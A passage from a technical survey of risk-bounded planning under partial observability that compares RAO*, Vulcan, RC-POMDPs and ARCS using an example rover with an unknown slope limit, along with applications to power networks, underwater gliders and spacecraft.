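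With a bound of 0.01, the same search produces a different plan. The scan again looks best at first, but after "lax" the limit is now about 0.014, and the planner has to discard the direct route there as well. The estimate for the scan falls to 4.56, which is still above 4. Exploring the other branch lowers it to 3, because the rover would now take the detour regardless of the scan result. The planner returns to the initial belief and chooses the detour without a scan.

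Like any other action in the tree, the scan links to one successor per observation. Some planners add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reducing uncertainty, but RAO* doesn't need one here. At a bound of 0.05, the scan raises expected reward from 4 to 7.44 because after one of the two reports the rover may take the direct route, which the bound otherwise forbids. If the scanner were no better than a coin toss, either report would leave the belief at 0.2 and the direct route forbidden, so the scan would only reduce the reward by 1. At a bound of 0.2, the rover may take the direct route at once, and the planner again skips the scan.

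Zhitnikov and Indelman object that admissible reward heuristics are hard to use when the reward depends on the belief, as it does when a designer rewards the agent directly for gaining information. The augmented model mostly avoids this difficulty because its reward still depends only on states and actions.

Adding $\theta$ to the state makes each belief longer, but it doesn't add branches unless it brings new actions or observations. It can also supply a better risk heuristic. For each candidate value of $\theta$, the designer computes the lowest violation probability that an agent could achieve if it knew that value, and then averages over the belief:

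$$h(b) = \sum_{x,\theta} b(x,\theta)\,\min_{\pi} \Pr(\text{violation} \mid x,\theta,\pi).$$

Knowing more can't raise the lowest achievable risk, so this heuristic never overestimates it. If the rover had no detour and had to reach its goal, the heuristic would give 0.2 at the start and 0.69 after a report of "strict", before the planner explored any further. But where the agent can always stop safely, the heuristic gives 0, so it removes nothing.

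### Power networks and science agents

Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on power supply restoration and autonomous science agents. Both domains come from practical problems, which makes them a stronger test than an invented grid world. Neither is explicitly about an unknown rule, but power restoration comes close.

Power supply restoration is an established planning benchmark based on electricity networks. Switches and circuit-breakers connect the lines, and bad weather can cause a permanent fault on a line. The breaker feeding that line then opens to prevent an overload, which also cuts power to healthy lines in the same area. The planner must open and close these switches and breakers to restore power to as many lines as possible, although the fault locations are uncertain.

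If the forbidden event is sending power into a faulty line, this problem has almost exactly the structure of the augmented model. The switch positions are the physical state $x$, and the set of faulty lines is $\theta$. The faults don't change while the operator works, and they determine which switch settings are unsafe. If each of ten lines may be faulty, $\theta$ has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible values, so even a small network requires a belief over far more values than the rover's two slope limits.

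Gathering evidence is also riskier here than scanning is for the rover. An operator can test a line for a fault by feeding it and seeing whether the breaker opens, but if it does, the operator has already sent power into a fault. A planner with a risk bound of 0.05 could run that test only on a line already believed to be sound, or on one where the risk of testing fit within the remaining allowance. A reliable fault sensor would serve the same purpose as the rover's scanner.

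A science agent is often uncertain about where it is or what it will find at a site. Uncertainty about position leaves the constraint known, and uncertainty about a site's contents affects the reward but need not affect the constraint. The science domain is therefore better evidence that RAO* can plan for useful observations under a risk bound than that it can handle a hidden constraint. Testing the latter would require varying how informative the agent's observations are about $\theta$ and checking whether the planner seeks them when their benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

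### Whether to allow randomised policies

RAO* returns deterministic policies, which assign a single action to each history. Santana and colleagues acknowledged that randomised policies are more powerful. In *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, Chatterjee, Elgyütt, Novotný and Rouillé show that the best deterministic policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best randomised one.

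The rover with a risk bound of 0.01 shows why. Its best deterministic plan is the detour, which earns 4 and has no risk. The plan with the scan earns 7.44, but its risk of 0.02 exceeds the bound. If the rover tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them, it earns 5.72 on average with a violation probability of exactly 0.01. Raising the reward for the direct route would increase the randomized plan's advantage without limit, because no deterministic plan within the bound could earn that reward.

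Khonji, Jasour and Williams raised the question of users' trust. Another objection to the coin toss is that half of the rovers would set out on a plan with twice the permitted risk. But a bound at the outset already averages over sensor readings and values of $\theta$, so someone who accepts those averages needs a further reason to reject an average over coin tosses. One such reason is that the designer is responsible for choosing to toss the coin, but doesn't choose the slope limit, and after an accident might have to explain to an inquiry why the rover was on the riskier plan.

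In practice the gap may be smaller than the worst case. If the model includes an observation irrelevant to the task, such as the last digit of a thermometer reading, a deterministic policy can use it in place of a coin flip. Where many small risks are available, the planner can also combine them to come close to the bound. The loss is greatest when there are a few large risks, which is often the case when the planner is uncertain about a single fixed rule.

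Santana, Thiébaux and Williams also used the other approach in a 2016 method, published with Felipe Trevizan, for constrained problems with fully visible states. The method searches over how often, on average, the agent takes each action, and these averages can naturally represent randomised policies.

### Stopping the search early

A robot often has to act before its planner has finished. An anytime algorithm can be interrupted and still return a usable answer with some guarantee of its quality. Chatterjee and colleagues show that RAO*, if interrupted, does not guarantee anything about the risk of its answer.

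Their counterexample has fully visible states. From the start $s$, the agent moves to $t$ or $u$ with equal probability. At $t$ it can choose action $a$, which safely earns a reward of 10, or action $b$, which is equally likely to earn a reward of 10,000 or reach a forbidden state. At $u$ every action leads to another forbidden state. The risk bound is 2/3.

Suppose the planner has explored $t$ and everything after it when time runs out, but has not explored $u$. A myopic risk heuristic, which ignores what may happen later, gives $u$ a risk of 0. The planner then estimates the risk of choosing $b$ at 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and accepts it. The true figure is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which is above the bound. Choosing $a$ would have kept the risk at 1/2. (The example also illustrates the case for randomising. An agent that chose $b$ with probability 2/3 would meet the bound exactly, and its expected reward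 after reaching $t$ would be about 3,300 before discounting, compared with 10.)

This flaw affects only interrupted searches, since a completed search would have explored $u$ and rejected $b$. The risk heuristic is safe for pruning because it is optimistic, but that also makes it unsafe to report as the actual risk. With an unknown constraint, the underestimate can be large. Suppose the rover's direct route begins with a long flat stretch on which it can't turn round. Until the search reaches the slope at the far end, a myopic heuristic estimates the risk of the whole route as 0, when it is actually 0.2.

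A planner can guard against this by keeping a second, pessimistic estimate of the risk. Chatterjee and colleagues' RAMCP algorithm starts with an upper bound of 1, simulates many possible futures, and lowers the bound as it finds enough that end with an acceptable payoff. It then solves a linear programme over the explored part of the tree to find the best probabilities for the next action. But RAMCP assumes that the agent can observe its rewards, and a robot that unknowingly enters a private room receives no observation that the room is private. A designer who wants to keep RAO* could instead attach a fallback to every unexplored belief, such as stopping or taking a known detour, and use the fallback's risk as the upper bound. With an unknown constraint, the fallback has to be safe under every plausible $\theta$, and no such fallback exists at $u$ in the counterexample.

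A later paper, *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024), discusses an algorithm that can stop searching at any time and still satisfy an averaged constraint, as measured on the part of the search tree built so far. The algorithm needs known upper and lower limits on future reward and explores only discrete spaces.

### What the pruning test leaves undecided

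Zhitnikov and Indelman make a related criticism that applies to both finished and unfinished searches. Passing the pruning test in RAO* is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the bound, so an action that passes may still be too risky. Suppose an action leads to two equally likely beliefs, and the safest plan from either has a risk of 0.08. The action's total risk is then 0.08, which exceeds a bound of 0.05. With a heuristic of 0 at both beliefs, the action passes. It still passes after the planner explores one belief, because the estimate is only 0.04. The planner rejects the action only after exploring the other belief, which raises the estimate to 0.08.

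The extra checks take time, but they don't make the final plan unsafe, because a finished plan no longer contains heuristic values. Zhitnikov and Indelman offer a test that only has to run once, and in their simulations it was much faster than the chance-constrained baseline, with the same collision performance. However, the test relies on a different constraint, which bounds the probability, over future observations, that the resulting sequence of beliefs is unsafe. It can't simply replace a limit on the violation probability itself.

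Researchers also disagree about whether RAO* finds the best deterministic policy. Santana and colleagues say it does, and Chatterjee and colleagues agree that it converges to an optimal deterministic policy. Khonji and colleagues, in their paper on autonomous vehicles, say it doesn't always return an optimal solution and doesn't bound how far from optimal the solution may be.

When beliefs share a risk budget, a planner that chooses their actions one at a time can miss the optimum. Suppose an observation leads to belief A or belief B with equal probability, and the overall risk bound is 0.05. A bold action has a risk of 0.1 at either belief, so the budget covers it at only one of them. It would add 2 to the reward at A or 10 at B. A planner that settles A first, on the optimistic assumption that B will need no risk, takes the bold action at A and leaves no budget for B. Its expected gain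 is 1 instead of the possible 5. This can't happen in ordinary AO*, because the best action at A doesn't depend on what the agent would do at B. To be sure of the optimum under a shared budget, a planner has to reconsider the two choices together.

That can take a lot of computation. Ayton and Williams, whose Vulcan planner uses sampling instead, report that RAO* computes optimal deterministic policies rapidly for very large problems when it has effective heuristics. In the worst case, though, it has to recompute the best policy each time it adds to the tree, and may end up going through every policy. With three actions, two observations and five decisions in a row, a policy specifies an action at 31 points, so there are $3^{31}$ policies, or about 600 trillion, even though the tree has only 1,555 beliefs at which the agent makes a decision.

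Ayton and Williams add that strong heuristics are hard to construct when the environment is not well known. This is a serious concern here, because an unknown constraint is a gap in that knowledge. The average over $\theta$ given above helps only if the designer can list the candidate rules and solve the problem for each. *ConstrainedZero*, by Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, instead trains neural networks to approximate the optimal value and policy, along with the probability of failure, so heuristics need not be written by hand. However, a learned estimate may be too high or too low, so a planner that pruned with it could discard a good action or keep a dangerous one.

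For problems with a fixed, short horizon, *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, by Khonji, Jasour and Williams, formulates the whole choice of policy as one integer linear programme, which handles competing branches such as A and B together. It also gives an approximation scheme with a proven limit on how far the reward can fall below the optimum. The user sets this limit, and the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision demanded. The scheme does not loosen the safety constraint.

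### Vehicles, and actions that take time

A car in traffic may have to react in milliseconds, which leaves little time for a tree search. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* uses an iterative version of RAO* and does much of the work offline. The designer computes a library of manoeuvres in advance, and the planner looks up the ones it needs while driving. Khonji and colleagues describe this application as restricted because it assumes known probabilities for what other drivers will do.

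They also propose their own ways to reduce the computation. The size of the search depends heavily on the number of actions, so they group actions into three levels: primitive actions such as braking, manoeuvres such as merging left, and longer sequences such as overtaking the car in front. To estimate the risk of a manoeuvre, they represent each vehicle's likely path as a tube of probable positions over time. Two vehicles risk colliding where their tubes overlap at the same moment.

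An unknown constraint would fit into such a library fairly easily. If the grip of a wet road is uncertain, the designer can store the risk of each manoeuvre under several levels of grip, and the planner can weight these values by its current belief about the grip to estimate the risk of the next manoeuvre. To plan several manoeuvres ahead, the planner would also need to know how the tyres' response during each manoeuvre should change that belief before the next.

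The standard CC-POMDP is also limited for vehicles and spacecraft because its actions happen one after another and have no duration, which is not enough for a plan with deadlines. In his thesis, Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana combined RAO* with a scheduler for activities of uncertain length. The resulting system, CLARK, produces branching plans that choose activities and their timing as observations arrive, while bounding the risk of violating the constraints. He tested the components against the leading methods of the time and then demonstrated the whole system. Khonji and colleagues also worked on extending CC-POMDPs to actions with duration, again using heuristic search to prune the tree, and Khonji and Khalifa later published a planner for constrained problems of this kind.

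Duration matters because gathering information takes time. Suppose the rover in the example also has to reach a relay station before a satellite passes out of range, and the scan adds 0.04 to the probability of missing that deadline. If the designer applies a single bound of 0.05 to deadline and slope together, the plan that scans first could exceed it, with a total risk of up to 0.06. The rover might then have to take the detour without finding out whether the slope was safe.

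## Planners for spacecraft and hazardous exploration

Exploration vehicles are sent to take measurements, but operators also want to limit the chance of losing the vehicle, so several planners for spacecraft and underwater robots weigh information against risk. Most use measurements to learn about what scientists hope to find, such as an oil seep or signs of life, and take the hazards from a map made in advance. An agent with an unknown constraint needs measurements it can use to learn about the hazard itself.

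### Landing and driving on mapped terrain

Ono and co-authors developed chance-constrained dynamic programming for problems such as planetary landing and rover driving. A terrain map supplies the forbidden areas, and the risk comes from disturbances that push the vehicle off course. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in every state. To enforce the risk bound, the planner adds a penalty for each unit of risk, solves the resulting unconstrained problem, and adjusts the penalty until the policy meets the bound. Ayton and Williams report that Ono, Kuwata and Balaram solved problems with up to millions of states this way in 2012.

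A planner that penalizes risk can miss the best plan that meets the risk bound. Ayton and Williams give an example with three actions. Any penalty below 125 leads to the riskiest action, which breaks the bound, and any penalty above 125 leads to the safest. The middle action is the best one that meets the bound, but no penalty leads to it.

Measurements make the problem much larger. Once the best action depends on past measurements, each history of moves and measurements is a separate state. A vehicle with eight possible moves and four possible measurements after each has $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, possible histories after nine moves. Dynamic programming would have to evaluate the reward and risk of every history for each risk penalty it tried.

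### Permitted risk that grows with reward

In a master's thesis at MIT, Benjamin Ayton (2017) introduced Risk-Bounded Adaptive Search, a method for vehicles that choose their route as readings come in. It tries to locate as many instances of a phenomenon as possible, such as life forms under Europa's ice, while keeping the probability of mission failure below a threshold the user sets.

The vehicle doesn't know where the phenomenon occurs and earns reward for information about it, but earns nothing directly for learning about hazards. A planner that maximises information in the usual sense undervalues sites that almost certainly contain the phenomenon, because there is little left to learn about them. A site with a probability of 0.5 carries 1 bit of uncertainty and one with a probability of 0.9 carries only about 0.47 bits, so the planner ranks the first higher even though the second is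 a better place to look. Ayton counts only information about instances that the vehicle has not yet observed, which steers it towards the likely sites, and reports that the vehicle locates more instances as a result.

In the thesis, Ayton also argues against a fixed risk bound, because a planner with a fixed allowance may pass up a good opportunity and save the risk for later, when taking it is less useful. Ayton instead let the permitted risk depend on the expected information gain over the planning horizon. Planning with a sampling-based search took about a tenth of the time of a full search, and the number of phenomena found differed by a few percent. However, a risk limit over one horizon does not by itself limit the risk of the whole mission, because risk accumulates over successive stretches.

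In Vulcan, Ayton and Williams apply the idea to expected reward in general. They replace the constant $\Delta$ with a risk-bounding function $\Delta(x)$, which gives the highest acceptable violation probability for a policy with expected reward $x$:

$$er(s_0,\pi) \le \Delta\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward under }\pi]\big)$$

Suppose $\Delta(x) = 0.002x$ for the rover with the unknown slope limit. The plan that scans first earns 7.44, so its permitted risk is about 0.015. Its actual risk is 0.02, so the rover has to take the detour. If the direct route were worth 20 instead of 10, the same plan would earn 14.84 and its permitted risk would be almost 0.03. The rover could then scan and take the direct route after a report of "lax", even though the slope would be no safer.

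Ayton and Williams require the function that maps reward to permitted risk to be concave and non-decreasing, so each further unit of reward permits at most as much extra risk as the one before. In their largest experiment, the function is $(1-e^{-0.4x})(0.015+0.001x)$, which permits a risk of about 0.017 at a reward of 5, 0.025 at 10 and 0.030 at 15.

Letting the permitted risk rise with the reward suits a mission whose owners bear the loss of the vehicle and also receive the benefit. It is harder to justify when the harm falls on other people, because the safety limit, unlike a constant bound, then depends on how highly the designer values the task. Under a linear function, doubling every reward would double the permitted risk, even if the designer only meant to change the units.

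### Checking one history at a time

A bound on a whole policy links all of its branches, which is why RAO* has to pass risk limits down the tree. Vulcan uses a test that applies to one history at a time. Let $r_i$ be the probability that action $i$ in a history causes a failure, and let $R = 1-\prod_i(1-r_i)$ be the combined risk of all its actions. The sequence execution risk of the history $h$ is

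$$ser(h) = \begin{cases} R/(1-R) & \text{if } h \text{ contains no failure} \\ 0 & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by $1-R$ makes the average of $ser$ over all histories equal the policy's violation probability. For example, the robot that makes two moves past a fire, each with a 0.1 chance of sliding in, has a combined risk of 0.19. Its safe history occurs with probability 0.81 and has a sequence execution risk of 0.19/0.81, or about 0.235. The average is therefore 0.81 × (0.19/0.81) = 0.19, the same as the violation probability.

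Vulcan accepts a history if $ser(h) \le \Delta(f(h))$, where $f(h)$ is a reward assigned to the history. If every history passes, the policy meets the bound:

$$er = \mathbb{E}[ser] \le \mathbb{E}[\Delta(f)] \le \Delta(\mathbb{E}[f]) \le \Delta(\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}])$$

The second inequality follows from Jensen's inequality because $\Delta$ is concave. The last holds if the average of $f$ is no higher than the expected reward.

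For $f$, Ayton and Williams use each action's average reward over its possible outcomes, because using the reward that the history actually earns can rule out good actions. Suppose an action almost always earns 10 and occasionally earns nothing. With $\Delta(0)=0$, the history that earns nothing is allowed no risk, so one unlucky outcome disqualifies the action.

The test is stricter than the original bound. With a constant bound of 0.05, it limits the combined risk of a history to 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. The difference is greater when some branches are riskier than others, because risk left unused in one history can't be used in another. The rover's scan plan has a total risk of 0.02, but after a report of "lax" the direct route has a risk of 0.027. Under a bound of 0.025, RAO* would accept this plan. Vulcan would reject it if it planned over the rover's beliefs, because the sequence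 execution risk of that branch is about 0.028.

Vulcan finds a policy with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and focuses on promising actions. It tries every action once, then favours those that have done well or have rarely been tried. When a simulated history fails the test at the planning horizon, Vulcan deletes the last action. If that leaves no action at a point in the tree, it also deletes the action that led there. When time runs out, a clean-up pass checks the immediate outcomes that the simulations missed. An interrupted search guarantees the bound only over the part of the tree it has explored.

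Vulcan assumes that the agent can observe its state and that a failure ends the mission. It could handle an unknown constraint if the agent noticed every violation. The belief over $\theta$ would then replace the state, and $r_i$ would rise or fall with new evidence. A robot that can unknowingly enter a private room would need separate beliefs for reward and risk, which Vulcan does not keep.

### How well Vulcan performed

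One set of experiments uses a game with three slot machines. Each machine has two known payouts, but the player is unsure which of two probabilities governs them and learns more about this from each play. Each play also has a known probability, between 0.0005 and 0.0015, of breaking the machine and ending the game. The player can stop at any time for a safe reward of 0.25 per remaining turn. Seeing the payouts helps the player predict future reward but not the chance of a breakdown.

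Ayton and Williams used an exhaustive version of the planner to measure how much reward the planner loses by using the stricter test. For games of two to eight turns with $\Delta(x) = 0.002x$, the loss was at most 3.32%. When they varied the function's slope in four-turn games, the loss averaged 4.45% among the cases with any loss. On six-turn games, the exhaustive version was 600 times faster than an integer programme that finds the best deterministic policy.

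RAO* was about twice as fast as Vulcan for games of up to seven turns. The two took similar times at eight turns, and Vulcan was about twice as fast at nine. With ten turns and a constant bound of 0.0125, RAO* took 3,516 seconds to find the optimum. Vulcan always returned a complete policy within 310 seconds, with an average loss of 1.2%.

RAO*'s risk heuristic helps little in the game, because the player can always stop safely. RAO* might do better on a landing, where the vehicle can't simply stop.

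The other experiment is closer to a real mission. A vehicle moves across a grid with known obstacles, and its position becomes less certain with every move. At each new place it takes a perfectly accurate sample and earns the sample's value as reward. It predicts the values at unvisited places with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby places tend to have similar values. Vulcan took three minutes to produce a policy for nine moves, which involves the 35 trillion histories mentioned above.

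In that policy, the vehicle goes through a narrow gap between obstacles if its samples have been high and turns away if they have been low. The samples change how much reward the vehicle expects, and so how much risk the function permits, but not its estimate of the chance of a collision in the gap. A vehicle with an unknown constraint could behave the same way for a different reason, such as readings that revealed more room between the obstacles than it had thought. Ayton and Williams chose the parameters to make this trade-off appear, so the experiment shows that Vulcan can plan at this scale but not how often the trade-off matters in practice.

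### Trials with underwater vehicles

Vulcan's policy for the vehicle covers four representative readings at each place. A real thermometer will almost never return exactly one of those values, so the vehicle has to replan from whatever reading it gets. If each new plan starts with a fresh risk allowance, the total risk can exceed the original bound. *Measurement Maximizing Adaptive Sampling with Risk Bounding Functions* (Ayton, Williams and Camilli, 2019) combines a sequence of approximate problems with a replanning strategy to guarantee the bound for the policy the vehicle actually follows, without listing every possible measurement in advance.

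Ayton and colleagues tested the method on real depth data with simulated measurements. According to MIT News' *Engineers program marine robots to take calculated risks*, the simulated mission was set east of Boston Harbor and used a survey by the US ocean agency NOAA. The vehicle travelled 15 metres deep and looked for warm water. At the lowest of three risk settings, it stayed in a safe area with no high temperatures, while at higher settings it went through a narrow chasm and reached a warm region. The team also ran 10,000 simulations in randomly generated environments. They report that Monte Carlo simulations confirmed that the failure bounds held.

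In December 2018 the researchers spent two weeks off Costa Rica testing this and other algorithms on underwater gliders. The planner's routes mostly agreed with those of the geologists on board, who were looking for oil seeps. MIT News also describes a climb up an underwater landslide, where the planner found a quick route that improved the team's understanding of the area but led to no seeps. The trip is useful evidence that the software can work on a real cruise, but it provides little evidence about the risk bound, because two weeks with no reported losses would be unsurprising whether the true failure probability was 1% or 5%.

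In the harbour test, the vehicle's temperature readings could not correct its depth chart. If the chart were old or coarse, the safe clearance would be an unknown constraint, and sonar readings would provide evidence about it.

*Query-Driven Adaptive Sampling* (Ayton, 2022), a doctoral thesis, describes a planner to which scientists can pose different questions in a query language. The planner did better than methods that maximise information about every variable in a search for hydrocarbon seeps and a fire-escape scenario. The thesis also extends risk-bounding functions to problems with many actions and continuous observations. A query about $\theta$ might be expressible in the language, but an agent that answered it for its own sake could spend time learning a limit that no worthwhile plan would approach.

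The thesis's work on environment models may be at least as useful for unknown constraints. Ayton adds directed links between variables to the Gaussian process, so experts can encode what they know about how one variable depends on another. A rover designer could use such links to relate soil type to grip, and a soil reading would then update the belief about the slope limit.

### Enterprise and the asteroid flyby

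Scientists and engineers have traditionally planned spacecraft missions separately. Ayton, Reeves and colleagues argue in *Toward Information-Driven and Risk-Bounded Autonomy for Adaptive Science and Exploration* (2020) that this leads to repeated redesigns and cautious operations that return less science. They present Enterprise, a plan executive (software that chooses activities and adjusts them during the mission). Enterprise models science and engineering operations together and searches for informative plans with acceptable risk. They applied it to two space exploration scenarios.

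Researchers at MIT and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) then used Enterprise in a simulated flyby of the asteroid 24 Themis. A small spacecraft photographs the asteroid at low resolution on approach and chooses which craters to examine as it passes. A 2021 project poster from JPL shows the planner choosing craters that cover as wide a range of features as possible. When the researchers lowered the camera's maximum turning speed, the planner chose different craters.

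Ingham, Rahmani and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Driven and Risk-Bounded Autonomy for Adaptive Science and Exploration*, describe a version in which the main spacecraft releases a scout cubesat, which flies past first and sends back images. The planner uses these images to choose its targets. If the camera then misses a crater, Enterprise revises the remaining observations. The team developed three alternative risk models for the mission. They single out the risk of missing important science because of pointing errors, which are worse when the camera views a crater at a steep angle.

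The scout's images therefore help the spacecraft find good craters, but the limit on the camera's turning speed is already known. The scout would inform the spacecraft about an unknown constraint if, for example, dust around the asteroid made the safe flyby distance uncertain and the scout could measure the dust. The spacecraft would then have to choose its flyby distance after receiving the scout's report, while it still had enough fuel and time to change course.

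### Life detection on Enceladus

Some belief-state planners for spacecraft have no risk bound. In *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning*, Kim, Warner and colleagues (2025) use a POMDP to operate the instruments of the Enceladus Orbilander, a proposed mission to a moon of Saturn. The hidden state is whether a sample contains life. Six instruments measure ten properties, from cell membranes to acidity, and a statistical network describes how those properties depend on each other and on the presence of life. At each step the spacecraft can run an instrument, collect more material, or declare the sample living or lifeless.

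The model penalises a wrong declaration by $\lambda$ and the use of sample material in proportion to $1-\lambda$. It forbids running an instrument without enough material, but the amount available is known. The model sets no limit on the probability of a wrong declaration. The planner computes the policy before launch and stores it as a table, so engineers can examine every decision in advance.

Kim and colleagues compared policies with the mission's own procedure, which fills the sample chamber and then runs all the instruments. They simulated each policy 10,000 times, with 200 steps per simulation. The table gives the percentage of living samples missed and of lifeless samples wrongly declared living.

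| Policy | Missed life, slow collection | False detection, slow collection | Missed life, fast collection | False detection, fast collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP, $\lambda=0.72$ | 31.7 | 31.9 | 12.9 | 18.6 |
| POMDP, $\lambda=0.935$ | 59.4 | 59.3 | 17.5 | 17.0 |
| Mission procedure | 72.4 | 68.9 | 42.1 | 43.3 |

The reported improvement of nearly 40% is in percentage points, so with slow collection the better policy cuts both kinds of error by more than half. Raising $\lambda$ increases the penalty for mistakes, yet with slow collection it nearly doubled the error rates. This shows the drawback of penalties, because a designer who wanted fewer than 5% false detections could not have worked out a suitable $\lambda$ in advance. Neither of these policies comes close to that target.

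The difference between slow and fast collection suggests one reason for this result. The more cautious policy takes more measurements, which use up material that the spacecraft must replace. In the transition model, each new collection also redraws whether the sample contains life, so earlier readings lose relevance.

### Scouting for the hazard itself

*A decentralized control policy for adaptive information gathering in hazardous environments* (2014) comes closer to planning with an unknown constraint. In it, a group of robots with noisy sensors tries to locate an unknown number of targets while avoiding hazards. The hazards are at unknown positions and cause robots to fail. The robots move in the direction that most increases mutual information, a measure of how much they can expect their observations to reveal. This objective can discourage dangerous moves, since a failed robot collects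 no more data, but it does not by itself keep the probability of failure below a chosen $\Delta$.

A helicopter that flies ahead of a rover could gather evidence about a traversability limit without putting the rover on the slope. NASA's Ingenuity flew on Mars alongside the Perseverance rover, so the combination is practical. Aerial images can show how steep the ground is, but the rover in the example already has that information. The unknown slope limit depends on grip, which the images show only indirectly, through signs such as ripples in loose sand.

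Suppose ripples are visible with probability 0.7 if the limit is strict and 0.2 if it is lax. If the helicopter sees none, the probability of the strict limit falls from 0.2 to about 0.09. A rover that took the direct route whenever there were no ripples would have a violation probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, above a bound of 0.05. If it took the direct route only when both the image and its own scan were favourable, and their errors were independent given the limit, the violation probability would fall to 0.006.

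The flight has its own risk, and the designer has to decide whether losing the helicopter counts as a violation. If it does, a single flight with a 0.03 chance of a crash uses more than half of a 0.05 risk bound. If it does not, the designer can model the loss as a penalty in the reward, and the planner will fly whenever the expected gain from choosing a better route exceeds the expected penalty.

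## A risk bound at every belief

Suppose the rover with the unknown slope limit has a risk bound of 0.2, and its scanner runs automatically without reducing the reward. If the bound applies only at the outset, the planner chooses the direct route regardless of the scan, because that route has a violation probability of exactly 0.2 and is the only plan that earns 10. In the 26% of runs where the scanner reports "strict", the probability that the slope is forbidden rises to 0.69, but the rover still drives onto it.

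The argument for a bound at every belief is that nothing in the rover's situation after a "strict" report justifies that drive. The report would have been "lax" in most other runs, but that doesn't make the drive safer in this one. An engineer watching the readings would stop the vehicle. A planner with a bound at every belief also rejects the drive, because its violation probability of 0.69 exceeds the bound of 0.2. The rover takes the detour instead, and its overall violation probability falls to 0.02.

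The objection is stronger when different people bear the risk in different runs. Suppose a company sells a cleaning robot to many households, and in one home in twenty the owner has left a note that makes it nearly certain the study is private. If the bound of 0.05 applies only at the outset, the robot may ignore every such note because the average risk over all homes stays just below 0.05, but the owners who left the notes would be unlikely to accept that reason.

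The risk bound for the whole fleet still holds under the stricter rule, because the initial belief is one of the beliefs that must meet the bound. However, the resulting policy earns less reward.

### The cave with two tunnels

Ho and colleagues make the argument with the rover in the cave. Tunnel A offers more reward than tunnel B, but it is rocky with probability 0.5, while tunnel B has no rocks. Driving over rock has a cost of 10 for wheel damage, and the limit on expected total cost is 5. Before the rover takes a reading, tunnel A has an expected cost of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which just meets the limit. A report of rock raises the probability to 0.8 and the expected cost to 8, while a clear report lowers them to 0.2 and 2.

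A C-POMDP allows the rover to enter tunnel A after either report, because the expected cost averaged over the two reports is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which meets the limit. In a simplified version of the problem, the rover can take B at once for a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 5, or approach A and read the sensor. Entering A earns 12 after either report, so the best C-POMDP policy approaches A and always goes in. In half of all runs, the rover enters A after a bad report, with an expected cost of 8, when it could still choose an action that meets the limit of 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" and attribute it to the problem definition rather than to any particular solver. Requiring a deterministic policy does not remove it, since the policy in the example is already deterministic.

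Replanning makes the rover do worse. Suppose it approaches A, gets the bad report and plans again with the same limit of 5. The new plan rules out A, so the rover turns away. In simulation, the replanning rover earned 6.12 on average. It would have earned 10 by taking B at the start, but it chose a plan worth 12 that it was never going to carry out in full.

The two versions of the plan differ because the branches share one limit. Whether the rover may enter A after the bad report depends on what it would have done after a clear one. Ordinary dynamic programming solves each later decision separately, so it can't handle such a problem directly.

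### An allowance that runs down

The recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP) adds a limit at every history the agent can reach. The limit is a running allowance $d$, which starts at $\hat c$ and shrinks as the agent acts:

$$d(h_0)=\hat c, \qquad d(h_{t+1})=\frac{d(h_t)-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

Here $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of action $a_t$ under the belief at the time. Dividing by $\gamma$ restates what remains in the units of the next step, because later costs count for less. A policy is admissible if, at every history $h_t$ that it can lead to, its expected cost from then on fits the allowance:

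$$V_C^\pi(b_t)\le d(h_t)$$

In the cave, approaching tunnel A has zero cost, so the allowance is still 5 after either report. The rover may enter A after a clear report, when the expected cost is 2, but not after a bad one. Approaching A is then worth about 6 and going through B is worth 10, so the planner sends the rover through B.

If we ignore the discount, the rule requires the expected costs along each possible sequence of observations to add up to no more than $\hat c$, so a low total on one sequence can't offset a high total on another. The rule is looser than a limit on the worst case, which would rule out tunnel A even after a clear report because a 0.2 chance of a cost of 10 remains.

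An unknown constraint fits this scheme if the designer assigns an undiscounted cost of 1 to the first violation and sets the initial allowance to $\Delta$. Suppose $\Delta$ is 0.05 and the rover first crosses loose ground with a 0.03 chance of tipping over, which leaves an allowance of 0.02. If its scan then reports "lax", the direct route adds about 0.97 × 0.027 = 0.026. This exceeds the remaining allowance, so the rover has to take the detour. A planner that reset the allowance to 0.05 would accept the direct route, and the total risk after that report would be about 0.056.

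Ho and colleagues prove that when the limits apply at every future step, some deterministic policy is optimal if any admissible policy exists. Choosing randomly between a bold plan and a cautious one can help in a C-POMDP, but it gains nothing here. The agent's history includes the action it chose, so each plan has to be admissible by itself, and the agent may as well always follow the one with the higher reward. Planners therefore don't need to consider whether users would trust a randomised policy.

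They also show that Bellman's principle of optimality holds for RC-POMDPs when the planner treats the belief and the allowance together as the state, since the pair $(b,d)$ contains everything relevant to later decisions. Under this principle, the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever point the agent has reached. The principle fails for C-POMDPs if the planner considers only the belief and the original limit. For RC-POMDPs, repeated backward updates over the pairs converge to a single optimal reward. The proof requires the starting estimates to identify correctly the pairs from which no admissible policy exists, so a solver has to find those pairs early.

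### The ARCS algorithm

ARCS (Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search) is the solver that Ho and colleagues built on these results. It grows a tree of histories and stores at each one the belief, the allowance, and upper and lower estimates of both reward and cost. Before the search starts, it computes a policy that minimises expected cost without regard to reward, and it uses this policy as a fallback wherever the tree ends. It then repeats three operations:

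1. **Sample.** It descends from the initial belief and adds new histories. Half the time it follows the most promising actions, and half the time it chooses at random.
2. **Back up.** It recalculates the estimates from the ends of the tree towards the start, and at each history prefers the action with the highest reward among those whose cost fits the allowance.
3. **Prune.** It deletes any history where even the lowest possible cost exceeds the allowance, and any action that could lead to such a history. It also deletes actions that an admissible alternative is certain to beat.

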